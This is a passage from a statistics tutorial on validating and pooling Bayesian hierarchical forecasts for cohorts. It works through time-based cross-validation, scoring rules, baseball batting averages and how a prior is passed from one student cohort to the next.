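| Later observations of known cohorts | The 2026 renewals of those who joined in 2021 to 2024 | Continuing curves that have already begun |
| A whole cohort | Every renewal of the 2023 cohort | Forecasting a cohort without data |
| All but the first observations of a mature cohort | The 2021 cohort after its first renewal | Completing the curve of a young cohort |
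| Everything after a cut-off date, which then moves forward | Renewals after 2023, then after 2024, then after 2025 | Forecasting as the analyst would have done each year |

Good results on one forecasting task don't guarantee good results on another. A model with a poor estimate of τ could forecast the fifth renewal of a cohort well when the first four are known, yet do badly on a cohort with no data.

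Many Bayesian programs offer leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one observation at a time and predicts it from the rest. According to the case study *Cross-validation for hierarchical models*, this is a valid test for predicting randomly missing data. But in a cohort table, the cells on either side of a hidden cell remain visible, so the model only has to fill a gap. Aki Vehtari (2018) explains in *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* that the right method depends on how the data arise and which parts are exchangeable. If the cohorts are exchangeable and the forecast is for a new one, the analyst should leave out a whole cohort at a time.

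Refitting the model for every hidden portion of the data can take a long time, so software often reweights the posterior draws from a single fit to approximate the posterior without the hidden data. But according to *Approximating leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, removing a whole cohort can change the posterior for that cohort's parameters too much for reweighting to work. With a dozen cohorts, refitting the model once for each cohort is usually safer.

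Moving the cut-off date forward comes closest to real forecasting. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) describe the procedure in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*. The analyst chooses a minimum amount of data, fits the model to everything up to that point, and forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead. The analyst then adds the next observations and repeats the process until the record ends. To save time, Bürkner and colleagues reweight the existing posterior draws after each step and refit the model only when a diagnostic shows that the weights have become unreliable. They advise moving all series forward together when the series depend on one another, as cohorts passing through the same years do.

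### How later data leak into a test

A test exaggerates a model's accuracy if the model learns from data that would not have existed when the forecast was made. This mistake is easy to make with cohort data, because hiding the later part of one cohort's record still leaves data from the same calendar years in the other cohorts' records.

Suppose the society's analyst removes the 2021 cohort's data after its first renewal, in 2022, and forecasts the later renewals. If the other cohorts' data stay complete, the model is still fitted to data on whether members who joined in 2022 and 2023 renewed in 2024. If a price rise in 2024 drove many members away, the forecast for the 2021 cohort will reflect it, even though nobody forecasting at the end of 2022 could have known about it.

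A test can make a model look much more accurate than it is if the model is fitted to data from other cohorts in the test year. Suppose a shared shock with a standard deviation of 3 points affects all renewals in a given year, and each cohort also varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecast made before that year would have a typical error of √(9 + 4), or 3.6 points. If the model is fitted to data from four other cohorts in the same year, it can estimate most of the shared shock, reducing the shock's remaining variance from 9 to 0.9. The typical error in the test then falls to √(0.9 + 4), or 2.2 points, although the model is no better at forecasting future years.

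To prevent this, the analyst must cut every cohort at the same calendar date. In *Leave-Future-Out Beyond Time Series*, Naguib (2026) applies the method to hierarchical survival models and also emphasises splitting by calendar time rather than by an observation's position in the data set. For the society, a cut at the end of 2022 leaves a single cell for fitting, so the test is impossible because there are no older cohorts to borrow from. A cut at the end of 2024 leaves six cells for fitting and nine for testing. Such a test may understate the accuracy of today's forecasts, because the model had fewer older cohorts to learn from then than it has now.

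Leaving out a whole cohort has a similar problem when cohorts follow a trend, because the model can use later cohorts to estimate the missing one, whereas a real new cohort has only earlier neighbours. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) shows the difference using a simulated series in which each value is 90% of the previous one plus a random step with a standard deviation of 1. Given the true parameters, the typical error is about 0.74 when predicting one missing value from its neighbours and about 2.1 when forecasting ten steps ahead. Leave-one-out testing would therefore make the ten-step forecasts look nearly three times as accurate as they are.

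Information from the test data can also leak into the model through the analyst's choices. If the analyst tries several priors or curve shapes and keeps the one with the best test results, those results are no longer a fair measure of how the chosen model will perform. A final comparison needs outcomes that were not used to choose the model.

### Coverage and scoring rules

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's intervals. If a model's 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes over many forecasts, they are calibrated at that level. But coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals are or how far outside them the misses fall. A forecaster could achieve 90% coverage by giving an interval of 0% to 100% nine times out of ten and a tiny interval the tenth time.

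The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks calibration at all levels at once. It is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred:

PIT = F(y)

The probability integral transform (PIT) value of an outcome y is F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. If the forecast for a cohort's renewal rate is normal with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and 57% renew, the PIT value is 0.27. Over many calibrated forecasts, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values that pile up at both ends indicate forecasts that are too narrow, and values that pile up in the middle indicate forecasts that are too wide. Too many low values mean that outcomes tend to fall below the forecasts. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) explains that fitting and testing a model on the same data also pulls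 PIT values towards one half. The model's forecasts can then look too wide when they are not.

A forecast can produce evenly spread PIT values without being informative. For the society's cohorts of 400, a forecast of the true rate that ignores each cohort's first renewal is calibrated over many cohorts, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Partial pooling is also calibrated, but its standard deviation is 2.1 points. To distinguish the two forecasts, the analyst needs a score that rewards precision as well as calibration.

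The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. Bürkner and colleagues add these scores over all the forecasts in a test. They prefer the logarithmic score to measures such as the root mean squared error because it reflects the quality of the whole forecast distribution instead of only its centre.

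The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a perfect forecast, which would jump from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. The analyst can calculate it from simulated forecasts as the average distance from the simulated values to the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated values.

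Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The scores differ in how heavily they penalise forecasts that gave the actual outcome a low probability. The table compares two normal forecasts centred on 60%, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points, when 60% of the cohort renews and when 40% does.

| Forecast | Log score if 60% renew | Log score if 40% renew | CRPS if 60% renew | CRPS if 40% renew |
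|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 5 | −2.5 | −10.5 | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| 60 ± 10 | −3.2 | −5.2 | 2.3 | 14.5 |

The narrow forecast scores better when 60% renew and worse when 40% do. On the log score, its gains from eight cohorts at 60% make up for its loss from one at 40%. On the CRPS, three cohorts at 60% are enough. A single unusual cohort can decide a comparison of log scores. This sensitivity is appropriate if an outcome to which the model gave almost no probability would have serious consequences, but it makes the comparison unstable when there are few cohorts. The CRPS is more stable, but it penalizes a model less for badly underestimating the probability of rare outcomes. When cohorts differ in scale, those with the largest numbers dominate the average CRPS.

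Neither score shows why a forecast failed, so it helps to check coverage and PIT values too. The CRPS scores one outcome at a time. A model could forecast each renewal well but wrongly treat the errors as independent, and its interval for the society's total membership would then be too narrow. An analyst can detect this by applying the log score to the joint distribution of all the outcomes.

Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* that several earlier applications of hierarchical Bayesian models, including forecasts of sales and electricity demand, did not evaluate the full predictive distribution.

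### What a dozen cohorts can show

Cohort studies rarely have enough cohorts for a precise test of coverage. Suppose a model's 90% intervals are exactly right and the analyst tests them on 12 independent cohorts. The number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probabilities of none, one and two misses are

0.9¹² + 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ + 66 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.28 + 0.38 + 0.23 = 0.89

Even a correct model's intervals would contain nine or fewer of the 12 outcomes about 11% of the time. Intervals that really cover only 80% of outcomes would contain ten or more about 56% of the time, and so would look satisfactory. The analyst would need roughly 70 independent cohorts to detect that fault four times out of five while wrongly rejecting a correct model no more than about 5% of the time.

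Cohorts that live through the same years are not independent, because a recession or a pandemic can push all their outcomes in the same direction. If the forecast errors of the 12 cohorts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the test provides about as much information on coverage as four independent cohorts. Correct 90% intervals then contain nine or fewer of the 12 outcomes about 16% of the time. The chance that they contain six or fewer rises from about 0.05% with independent errors to almost 4%. If every cohort had the same error, 12 cohorts would provide no more information than one.

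When an analyst leaves out one observation at a time, each forecast uses almost the same data as the others. Tesso and Vehtari prove that this overlap makes the PIT values depend on one another in finite samples, so standard tests for uniformity reject too rarely and can miss a badly calibrated model. They propose tests that allow for the dependence.

Several observations from one cohort are not independent tests of a model. If the model sets a cohort's level too high, its forecasts for the second, third and fourth renewals will probably all be too high. *Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model* (Susmann and Alkema, 2024) deals with this problem in forecasts for countries, which play the role of cohorts. Its model estimates how fast an indicator, such as the average number of children per woman, changes at each level it passes through.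 The model describes this relationship with B-splines, flexible curves built from short polynomial pieces, and shares information about the curves' shape between countries.

The test fits the model to all countries' data from before a cut-off year and forecasts the later data. The cut-offs are 2003, 2008 and 2013 for fertility, and 2010 and 2015 for the use of modern contraception. Because errors within a country are likely to be correlated, only the latest held-out observation for each country is scored. This stops countries with many held-out observations from dominating the result. Using the same cut-off for every country also prevents later data from one country from informing the forecast for another. But the test provides little information about accuracy in the years between the cut-off and the last observation. It also leaves out countries with no data before the cut-off, so it doesn't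 test forecasts that rely entirely on data from other countries.

Scoring one observation per country doesn't remove the correlation between countries, and results for a single region can rest on few cases. With the 2003 cut-off, the 80% intervals of the chosen fertility model contained 85% of outcomes overall but only 72% in Asia (31 of 43 countries). Even if the countries were independent, intervals with true 80% coverage would contain 31 or fewer of the 43 outcomes about 14% of the time. Susmann and Alkema also used the validation results to choose how flexible the curves should be, so the chosen version's scores may be slightly too favourable.

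## Batting averages: predicting a season from its first weeks

The simplest test of partial pooling uses baseball players in place of cohorts. A player's batting average is hits divided by at-bats, the attempts that count towards the average. The forecaster sees each player's results from the first weeks of a season and predicts their average for the rest of it. Unlike cohorts, players have no curve to complete and do not arrive in order, so the forecaster only has to decide how far to pull each early average towards the others.

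### Eighteen players after 45 at-bats

James and Stein proved in 1961 that, when estimating three or more normal means, pulling the separate averages towards a chosen point reduces the expected total squared error, whatever the true means are. Few statisticians used the result, and John Tukey said in 1972 that it would reduce the error by no more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris tested the method on the 1970 baseball season in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975).

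They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme player to suit the method badly. Clemente had 45 at-bats by 26 April. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats that day or a week later. The method required equal sampling variances, hence the equal numbers of at-bats. The variance of a batting average also depends on the player's true rate, so Efron and Morris transformed each average y:

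x = √45 × arcsin(2y − 1)

On this scale, every player's sampling variance is close to 1. For k players with mean x̄, the James–Stein estimate for player i is

x̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V)(xᵢ − x̄), where V = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The factor 1 − (k − 3)/V is an estimate of the shrinkage weight w. If the true means are normal with variance τ², then (k − 3)/V is an unbiased estimate of 1/(τ² + 1), the weight on the common mean. In this approach, called empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates the common distribution from the data and then treats it as known.

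V was about 19 for these players. Eighteen players of identical ability would produce a V of 17 on average, so chance could explain most of the spread. The common mean therefore received a weight of 0.791 and each player's own average a weight of 0.209.

The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 on the transformed scale, and the James–Stein estimates had 5.01, a reduction of 71%. Predicting the common mean for every player would have achieved most of that reduction, with a total of about 5.7.

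| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Shrinkage improved the forecasts for 15 of the 18 players, all but Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Clemente's forecast was only slightly worse, at 56 points (thousandths) too low with shrinkage and 54 too high without it. Swoboda and Rodriguez were below-average hitters whose early averages happened to be nearly right, so shrinkage made their forecasts less accurate. James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error, so the forecast for any single player can still get worse.

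Clemente's record from earlier years was good evidence that .290 was too low, but the model did not include it. As a partial remedy, Efron and Morris limited how far an estimate could move from the player's own average. A loose limit raised Clemente's estimate to .334 and cut the total error to about 4.5. A tighter one gave .351, very close to the actual .346, but raised the total error to about 5.8. Both limits made the forecast worse for Thurman Munson, who had started badly and then hit .316. A limit improves forecasts for players who really are extreme but worsens them for those who have merely been lucky or unlucky, and 45 at-bats are too few to tell the two groups apart.

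### The same players with three kinds of pooling

Bob Carpenter refitted these data for the Stan tutorial mentioned earlier, using complete pooling, no pooling and the tutorial's two versions of partial pooling (beta and log odds). The p-values in the table are for posterior predictive checks on the spread between players in the first 45 at-bats. The log scores are for the rest of the season, which was not used to fit the models.

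| Model | Clemente's ability (80% interval) | p-value for spread | Held-out log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | .27 (.25–.29) | 0.33 | −74.7 |
| No pooling | .40 (.31–.50) | 0.99 | −97.2 |
| Partial pooling, beta | .32 (.26–.39) | 0.77 | −74.3 |
| Partial pooling, log odds | .29 (.25–.35) | 0.55 | −71.6 |

Only the model without pooling fails the check. In 99% of its simulated data sets, the players differ more than they did in the real data. Its estimates already contain the chance variation of the first 45 at-bats, and the simulation adds the same amount again. Complete pooling passes, even though it assumes that all players have the same ability, which long playing records make very unlikely. The check cannot detect the real differences with so few at-bats.

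No pooling also has the worst held-out score, but the gap in the table is too large. The tutorial calculates the scores from 10,000 posterior draws, which tends to make them too low when every player has a separate parameter. The exact score for no pooling is about −82. The two partial pooling scores are probably also too low, though by less, so the table may understate partial pooling's small advantage over complete pooling. The scores are also not quite those of the original 18 players. The tutorial's data include Billy Williams, who hit .330 over the rest of the season, instead of the Williams in the 1975 table, who hit .256.

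The full Bayesian model also shows how uncertain the amount of shrinkage is. Efron and Morris's single weight is equivalent to counting the common distribution as about 170 at-bats. In the beta version, the 80% interval for that number runs from about 25 to 211, so a player's own 45 at-bats could get anywhere from 18% to 64% of the weight. The two versions also give different forecasts. For Clemente, who ended at .352, the probability of finishing the season at .400 or better was 9% in the beta version and 3% in the log-odds version, compared with 51% without pooling.

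### A full season with unequal records

Efron and Morris's players all had the same number of at-bats. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) dropped that restriction and used Major League records from April to June 2005 to predict averages for the rest of the season. Brown fitted the models to the 567 players with at least 11 at-bats in the first half, and tested them on the 499 who also had at least 11 in the second.

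Brown's transformation also allows for small samples. For H hits in N at-bats,

x = arcsin √((H + ¼)/(N + ½))

has a variance of about 1/(4N), so each player's shrinkage weight in the normal two-level model is w = τ²/(τ² + 1/(4N)).

The next table gives each method's total squared error as a fraction of the error from using the raw first-half average. Brown first subtracted the chance variation expected in the second half from these errors, so a forecaster who knew every player's true ability would score about zero. For the last two columns, Brown fitted the models separately to pitchers and to everybody else.

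| Method | All players | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw first-half average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the group | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Normal model, maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Normal model, fully Bayesian | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Normal model, method of moments | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| James–Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

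The raw average did worst in every column. But when Brown fitted the models to all the players together, two standard versions of partial pooling did slightly worse than a method that ignored individual records.

### When the amount of data is related to ability

Teams choose pitchers for their pitching, and pitchers bat rarely. In the first half of 2005 they averaged about 25 at-bats and hit .153, while other players averaged about 158 at-bats and hit .255. Even among non-pitchers, those with higher averages tended to have more at-bats. A player's number of at-bats was therefore evidence of his ability, but under the normal model ability has the same distribution regardless of the number of at-bats.

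This harms the forecasts in two ways. First, the model estimates the common mean mostly from players with long records, who are better hitters. The maximum likelihood version estimated this mean at about .266, while the simple average over players was about .240. Second, that version estimates τ mainly from the regular players, whose averages lie close together, so τ is too small and the model shrinks almost every estimate nearly all the way to .266.

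The estimates are least accurate for players with few at-bats. Brown's simulations use a τ² of 0.0011, which gives a player with 158 at-bats a weight of 0.41 on their own record and a player with 25 at-bats a weight of 0.10. A typical pitcher hitting .150 would then get an estimate of about .25, but pitchers actually hit .145 in the second half. When Brown weighted the errors by first-half at-bats, so that regular players counted for more, the maximum likelihood model's relative error fell from 0.90 to 0.61.

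Averaging over the uncertainty in τ did not help. The fully Bayesian model, with flat priors for μ and τ², gave almost the same estimates as maximum likelihood because both assumed that all players were exchangeable regardless of their at-bats.

The three methods that did better on the full set of players make the same assumption but are less sensitive to its failure. The method of moments weights every player equally when estimating τ, so the pitchers' low averages count fully and the estimate is larger. The James–Stein formula shrinks all players by the same proportion, so it doesn't shrink pitchers more than others. The nonparametric method estimates the shape of the common distribution instead of assuming it is normal. Its estimate partly captures the cluster of very low averages, so it shrinks those players less towards the overall mean.

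Modeling pitchers and other players separately works better than any of these methods. It reduces the maximum likelihood model's relative error from 0.90 to a little under 0.3, if we combine the last two columns of Brown's table in proportion to the raw errors in each group. Within each group, predicting the group's mean does about as well as the more elaborate methods. Brown's simulations suggest that the small differences between them might not recur in another season.

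Analysts can also use the number of at-bats directly. Weinstein, Ma and colleagues (2015) did this in *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean*. They sorted Brown's players into groups with similar numbers of at-bats and shrank each player's estimate towards the group mean, with a separate amount of shrinkage for each group. This reduced the relative error to 0.30 without any information about who was a pitcher. A version that used the data to choose the group boundaries reached 0.29.

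The drawback of grouping is that each group has fewer players from which to estimate a mean and a spread. When Weinstein and colleagues analysed pitchers separately, their method had a relative error of 0.18, against 0.09 for the best competitor that shrank all pitchers towards one mean. Among pitchers the number of at-bats had almost no correlation with the batting average, so there was little to gain from grouping. The results for non-pitchers were less clear. Grouping had a higher error on the actual second half (0.33 against 0.26), but a lower average error (0.18 against 0.22) when Weinstein and colleagues randomly reassigned each player's hits between the two halves.

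The value of pooling also depends on how much data each player has. With only one month of records, the overall mean had a quarter of the raw average's error. With five months, among non-pitchers, its error was 96% of the raw average's. Brown estimated that a non-pitcher would need about a season and a half of at-bats before the raw average predicted as well as the group's mean, and a pitcher would need more than three seasons. The calculation assumes that ability stays constant.

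### Why a cohort has few observations

A cohort can have few observations just because it is young. The society's 2025 cohort has one renewal date on record because only one has passed, and that would be true however loyal its members were. The short record is therefore no reason to expect the cohort to differ from older ones, and pooling can safely make up for the missing observations if the cohorts are otherwise comparable.

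Only 25 people joined in 2025, compared with several thousand in each earlier year, and whatever caused the fall may also affect renewals. If a scandal put most people off, those who did join may soon leave. If the society stopped advertising and only committed enthusiasts found it, they may renew more often than usual. The standard model doesn't account for either possibility. Because the cohort is small, the model gives its data a weight of just 0.14 and relies mostly on the older cohorts, even though the fall in numbers is a reason to doubt that they are comparable.

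Baseball analysts could estimate the relationship between at-bats and ability from hundreds of players. The society has only four older cohorts, all large, so its data don't show how small cohorts behave. Its analyst would have to find out why so few people joined, then either shift that cohort's prior mean or give its prior a standard deviation larger than τ.

The same problem can arise within a cohort if the analyst models members individually. Someone who joined in 2021 could have made five renewal decisions by the end of 2026. A member with only two on record has so few because they left at the second renewal. A model will overestimate this member's loyalty if it treats them as a typical member with missing data and shrinks the estimate towards the average.

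## Student cohorts: last year's posterior as this year's prior

A lecturer who wants to predict early in the term which students will struggle in the final exam may have only last year's cohort to learn from. In *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors*, Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to one cohort and used its posterior as the prior for the next.

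### The course and the models

The course is compulsory first-year mathematics for business students at a large public university in southern Germany. The first cohort took it in the winter of 2022/23 and the second a year later, with the same lecturer, materials and grading standards. The analysis covers only students who sat the exam on its first date, 307 in the first cohort and 323 in the second. Those who waited for the second date may be weaker on average, so Schwerter and colleagues warn that a real early-warning system might do worse.

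Each week, students could watch solution videos containing multiple-choice questions and work on an online exercise. The six weekly predictors are the shares of video questions answered and answered correctly, the shares of exercise problems attempted and solved, the time spent on the exercise, and how long before the deadline the student first opened it. Each week's model keeps the predictors from all earlier weeks, so by week 10 it has more than 50 coefficients.

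The main outcome is whether a student is "at risk", meaning a grade of 3.3 or worse on the German scale, where 1.0 is the best grade and 5.0 is a fail. About 51% of each cohort were at risk. A logistic regression estimates each student's probability of being at risk and flags those at 50% or more. A linear regression predicts exam points, from 0 to 83, and an ordinal regression predicts which of 11 grades the student will get.

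For each type of model, Schwerter and colleagues

1. fitted a model for every week to 75% of the first cohort, using a flat prior, and tested it on the other 25%;
2. chose the week with the best predictions and refitted that week's model to the whole first cohort;
3. gave each coefficient in the second cohort's models a normal prior centred on its posterior mean from the first cohort, with the posterior standard deviation multiplied by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 or 6;
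4. fitted the second cohort's models for each week up to week 10, again using 75% of students for fitting and 25% for testing, and compared the results with those from a flat prior.

In the first cohort, predictions improved little after week 6. The logistic model's priors still came from week 13, which had the highest average of accuracy (71%) and sensitivity (81%). Sensitivity is the share of at-risk students the model flags. A later week also provides priors for more of the weekly predictors. The linear model's priors came from week 6 and the ordinal model's from week 15.

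### Results for the second cohort

The logistic model gained most in week 3, when the informative prior raised accuracy from 67% to 74% and sensitivity from about 69% to 81%. But the test set had only about 81 students, so the table converts the reported percentage changes into numbers of students, for priors with unscaled standard deviations.

| Week | Errors, flat prior | Errors, informative prior | At-risk students missed, flat prior | At-risk students missed, informative prior |
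|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 | 25 | 26 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 27 | 26 | 11 | 8 |
| 9 | 26 | 29 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 23 | 28 | 9 | 8 |

Over these eight weeks, missed students fell from 91 to 70, but false alarms rose from 115 to 133, so total errors hardly changed. Much of the gain in sensitivity came from flagging more students, and lowering the 50% threshold could have a similar effect. Flagging more students may be worthwhile, since Schwerter and colleagues consider a missed student worse than a false alarm, but these results are weak evidence that the prior made the model better at telling students apart.

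The ordinal model's accuracy in week 2 rose from 51% to 72% with the narrowest prior. But this measure counts a prediction as correct if it is within three grade steps of the truth. Predicting 3.3 for everybody would count as correct for every student with a grade of 2.3 or worse, which includes the whole at-risk group. The 72% is therefore not comparable with the logistic model's 59% in the same week. The linear model's typical error was about 13 points at best, and it grew as the prior narrowed.

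To show uncertainty, Schwerter and colleagues repeated each prediction 1,001 times with different posterior draws and reported the median. This reflects uncertainty about the coefficients, but not the chance variation in which students were in the test set. With 81 students, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 74% runs from roughly 64% to 82%. The improvement in week 3 could also be partly luck. If the two versions of the model disagreed about 14 students, one of them would be right about at least 10 of those students about 18% of the time by chance alone. The week 3 result was also the best among nine weeks and five prior widths.

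The study does not report the coverage of its predictive intervals. Calibration matters if lecturers use the probabilities to decide whom to help. He et al. make the same argument about interventions aimed at marginal students in *Identifying At-Risk Students in Massive Open Online Courses*.

A more serious limitation is that the week 3 model was fitted to the final exam results of about 242 students in the second cohort, and no lecturer has those results in week 3. *Delving Deeper into MOOC Student Dropout Prediction* (Whitehill, Mohan and colleagues, 2017) examined this problem in 40 Harvard online courses and found that training and testing on the same course can overstate accuracy by several percentage points, because the outcomes become available only when the course ends.

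A lecturer forecasting in the third week would have the second cohort's predictors but not its outcomes. Those data would provide no information about the coefficients, so the posterior would be the same as the prior from last year. With a flat prior, no forecast would be possible. The comparison therefore understates how much a lecturer needs the older cohort, and it does not test how well last year's coefficients predict on their own. The number of exam results used for fitting was also the same every week, which casts doubt on the explanation that the prior helped most in early weeks because data were scarce.

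### Why passing on a posterior is complete pooling

Write β for the model's parameters, and y₁ and y₂ for the outcomes of the first and second cohorts. After the first cohort, the posterior is

p(β | y₁) ∝ p(y₁ | β) p(β)

Using it as the prior for the second cohort gives

p(β | y₁, y₂) ∝ p(y₂ | β) p(β | y₁) ∝ p(y₂ | β) p(y₁ | β) p(β)

Fitting both cohorts together with a single β would give exactly the final expression. If the parameters stay the same and the cohorts' outcomes are independent given β, updating one cohort at a time is complete pooling.

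Using one cohort's posterior as the next cohort's prior is simplest with yes-or-no outcomes. *Bayesian Framework for Multi-Source Data Integration* (2022) gives the formula for a series of studies with a beta prior, where each update adds the new successes and failures to the prior's two parameters. In the first mathematics cohort, 158 students were at risk and 149 were not, so a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior becomes Beta(159, 150). The second cohort adds 166 and 157, giving Beta(325, 307). A single update using all 630 students gives the same result.

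The equality holds only if the analyst passes on the whole joint posterior. Schwerter and colleagues passed on a separate normal distribution for each coefficient, which discards the correlations between them. Suppose two coefficients each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, as can happen when two predictors measure nearly the same thing. The standard deviation of their sum is 0.45, but it would be 1.41 under separate priors.

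The coefficients also change meaning from week to week. In a model for week 13, the coefficient for the week 3 exercise compares students with the same record in all the other weeks. In a model for week 3, the same coefficient also reflects whatever that exercise indicates about later work. So the best value could differ between the two models even if the cohorts were identical.

### Widening the prior between cohorts

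A hierarchical model allows the parameter to change between cohorts. Suppose a lecturer wants to know how many more exam points students score if they complete the week 3 exercise. Last year's estimate was 12 points with a standard error of 2. This year, a small group sits the exam early, and their results give an estimate of 4 points with a standard error of 4.

If the between-cohort standard deviation τ is known and the prior for the common mean is flat, last year's estimate provides a prior for this year's parameter with variance

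σ₁² + 2τ²

where σ₁ is last year's standard error. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Power priors for replication studies*, derive this result for an original study and its replication. The term 2τ² is the earlier formula for a new cohort, τ²(1 + 1/J), with a single older cohort.

If τ is 3 points, the prior variance is 4 + 18 = 22, so the standard deviation increases from 2 to 4.7 before the lecturer adds this year's data.

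| Method | Prior for this year | Weight on last year | Estimate for this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | Flat | 0% | 4.0 ± 4.0 |
| Posterior passed on unchanged | 12 ± 2 | 80% | 10.4 ± 1.8 |
| Hierarchical model, τ = 3 | 12 ± 4.7 | 42% | 7.4 ± 3.0 |

If the lecturer uses last year's posterior unchanged as this year's prior, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.8 however much the two years disagree. *The Sequential Nature of Science* (Mikhaeil, Green and Blei, 2025) points out that a model with one common parameter cannot become less certain when results conflict. A hierarchical model that also estimates τ can become less certain, because a surprising result is evidence that τ is larger than previously thought.

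The difference grows as cohorts accumulate. After ten earlier cohorts, each with a standard error of 2, plain updating gives the next cohort a prior standard deviation of 0.6 points. The hierarchical model gives 3.2, because the next cohort can still differ from the average of the first ten.

Schwerter and colleagues expect old information to lose its value as courses change, and call for a way to reduce its weight gradually. A random walk does this by adding variance every year. If the lecturer adds a variance of 18 each year, the latest cohort eventually gets about 84% of the weight in the next prior, the one before it 13%, and all earlier cohorts together less than 3%.

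Multipliers above 1 in the mathematics study also widen the prior. Multiplying a standard deviation by 3 divides the information by 9, so the 307 older students count as about 34. A multiplier of 6 reduces them to about 9. With a multiplier of 0.5, they count as 1,228 students, which no value of τ can justify. The 0.5 multiplier gave some of the best results, perhaps because the narrower priors partly made up for the discarded correlations.

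For a multiplier η, the equivalent between-cohort variance is

τ² = (η² − 1)σ₁²/2

The width of last year's posterior for each coefficient depends on how precisely the first cohort measured it. Widening every posterior by the same multiplier therefore amounts to assuming that poorly measured coefficients vary more between cohorts, whether or not they do. Pawel and colleagues make the same criticism of power priors, a related method common in clinical trials.

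### What two cohorts reveal about τ

Two cohorts provide only one difference from which to estimate τ. In the example, the estimates differ by 8 points, and sampling error alone would give that difference a variance of 4 + 16 = 20. Subtracting 20 from 8² and halving the result gives an estimate of 22 for τ², or 4.7 points for τ. But the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to about 180 points, on an exam with a maximum of 83, so the prior for τ largely determines how much the model borrows.

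Two quite different cohorts can produce similar estimates by chance, so close agreement doesn't prove that τ is small. Pawel and colleagues analysed a psychology experiment in which the original study and a replication both found an effect of 0.21. The 95% interval for the weight to give the original data still ran from 12% to 100%.

A model with many coefficients offers more evidence about τ. If the analyst puts the predictors on a common scale and assumes the same τ for all of them, more than 50 differences between the two cohorts show how much the coefficients typically changed. But these differences all come from the same pair of years. In the mathematics course, the lecturer and materials were the same in both years, so the differences cannot show how much the coefficients would change under a new lecturer.

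In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used five academic years of data from an online learning platform to test four kinds of model that track students' knowledge. All four could lose accuracy on newer data. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing was the most stable, while more complex models based on attention, a neural-network technique, lost accuracy much faster.

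### Detecting a change in the first weeks

A change in teaching may show up quickly in the predictors. Suppose students solved 70% of the week 3 problems last year but 55% this year. With more than 300 students in each cohort, the drop is unlikely to be chance. If this year's students are weaker, last year's coefficients may still be right, and more students are at risk. If the exercise was harder, the same coefficients will raise too many false alarms. The lecturer could rank students within their cohort, which would correct for a harder exercise but hide a real decline.

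To find out whether the coefficients themselves have changed, the lecturer needs outcomes. A graded quiz could provide some, provided it tests the same skills as the final exam. The lecturer can then check whether the new estimate conflicts with the prior. For a normal prior with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and a new estimate y with sampling variance σ², Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, give the p-value

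p = 2[1 − Φ(|y − μ₀| / √(σ² + σ₀²))]

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For the estimates of 12 and 4 points, p is 0.07 if the lecturer passes on last year's posterior unchanged and 0.19 with the widened prior. Neither is strong evidence of a change, even though the estimated benefit of the exercise has fallen by two thirds.

Whitehill and colleagues trained models on a substitute outcome that is available during the course, whether students had been active in the previous week. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random student who earns a certificate above a random student who doesn't. Training on the substitute gave 87.3%, compared with 90.2% for training on the same course's final outcomes. But a change in the final exam would not show up in recent activity.

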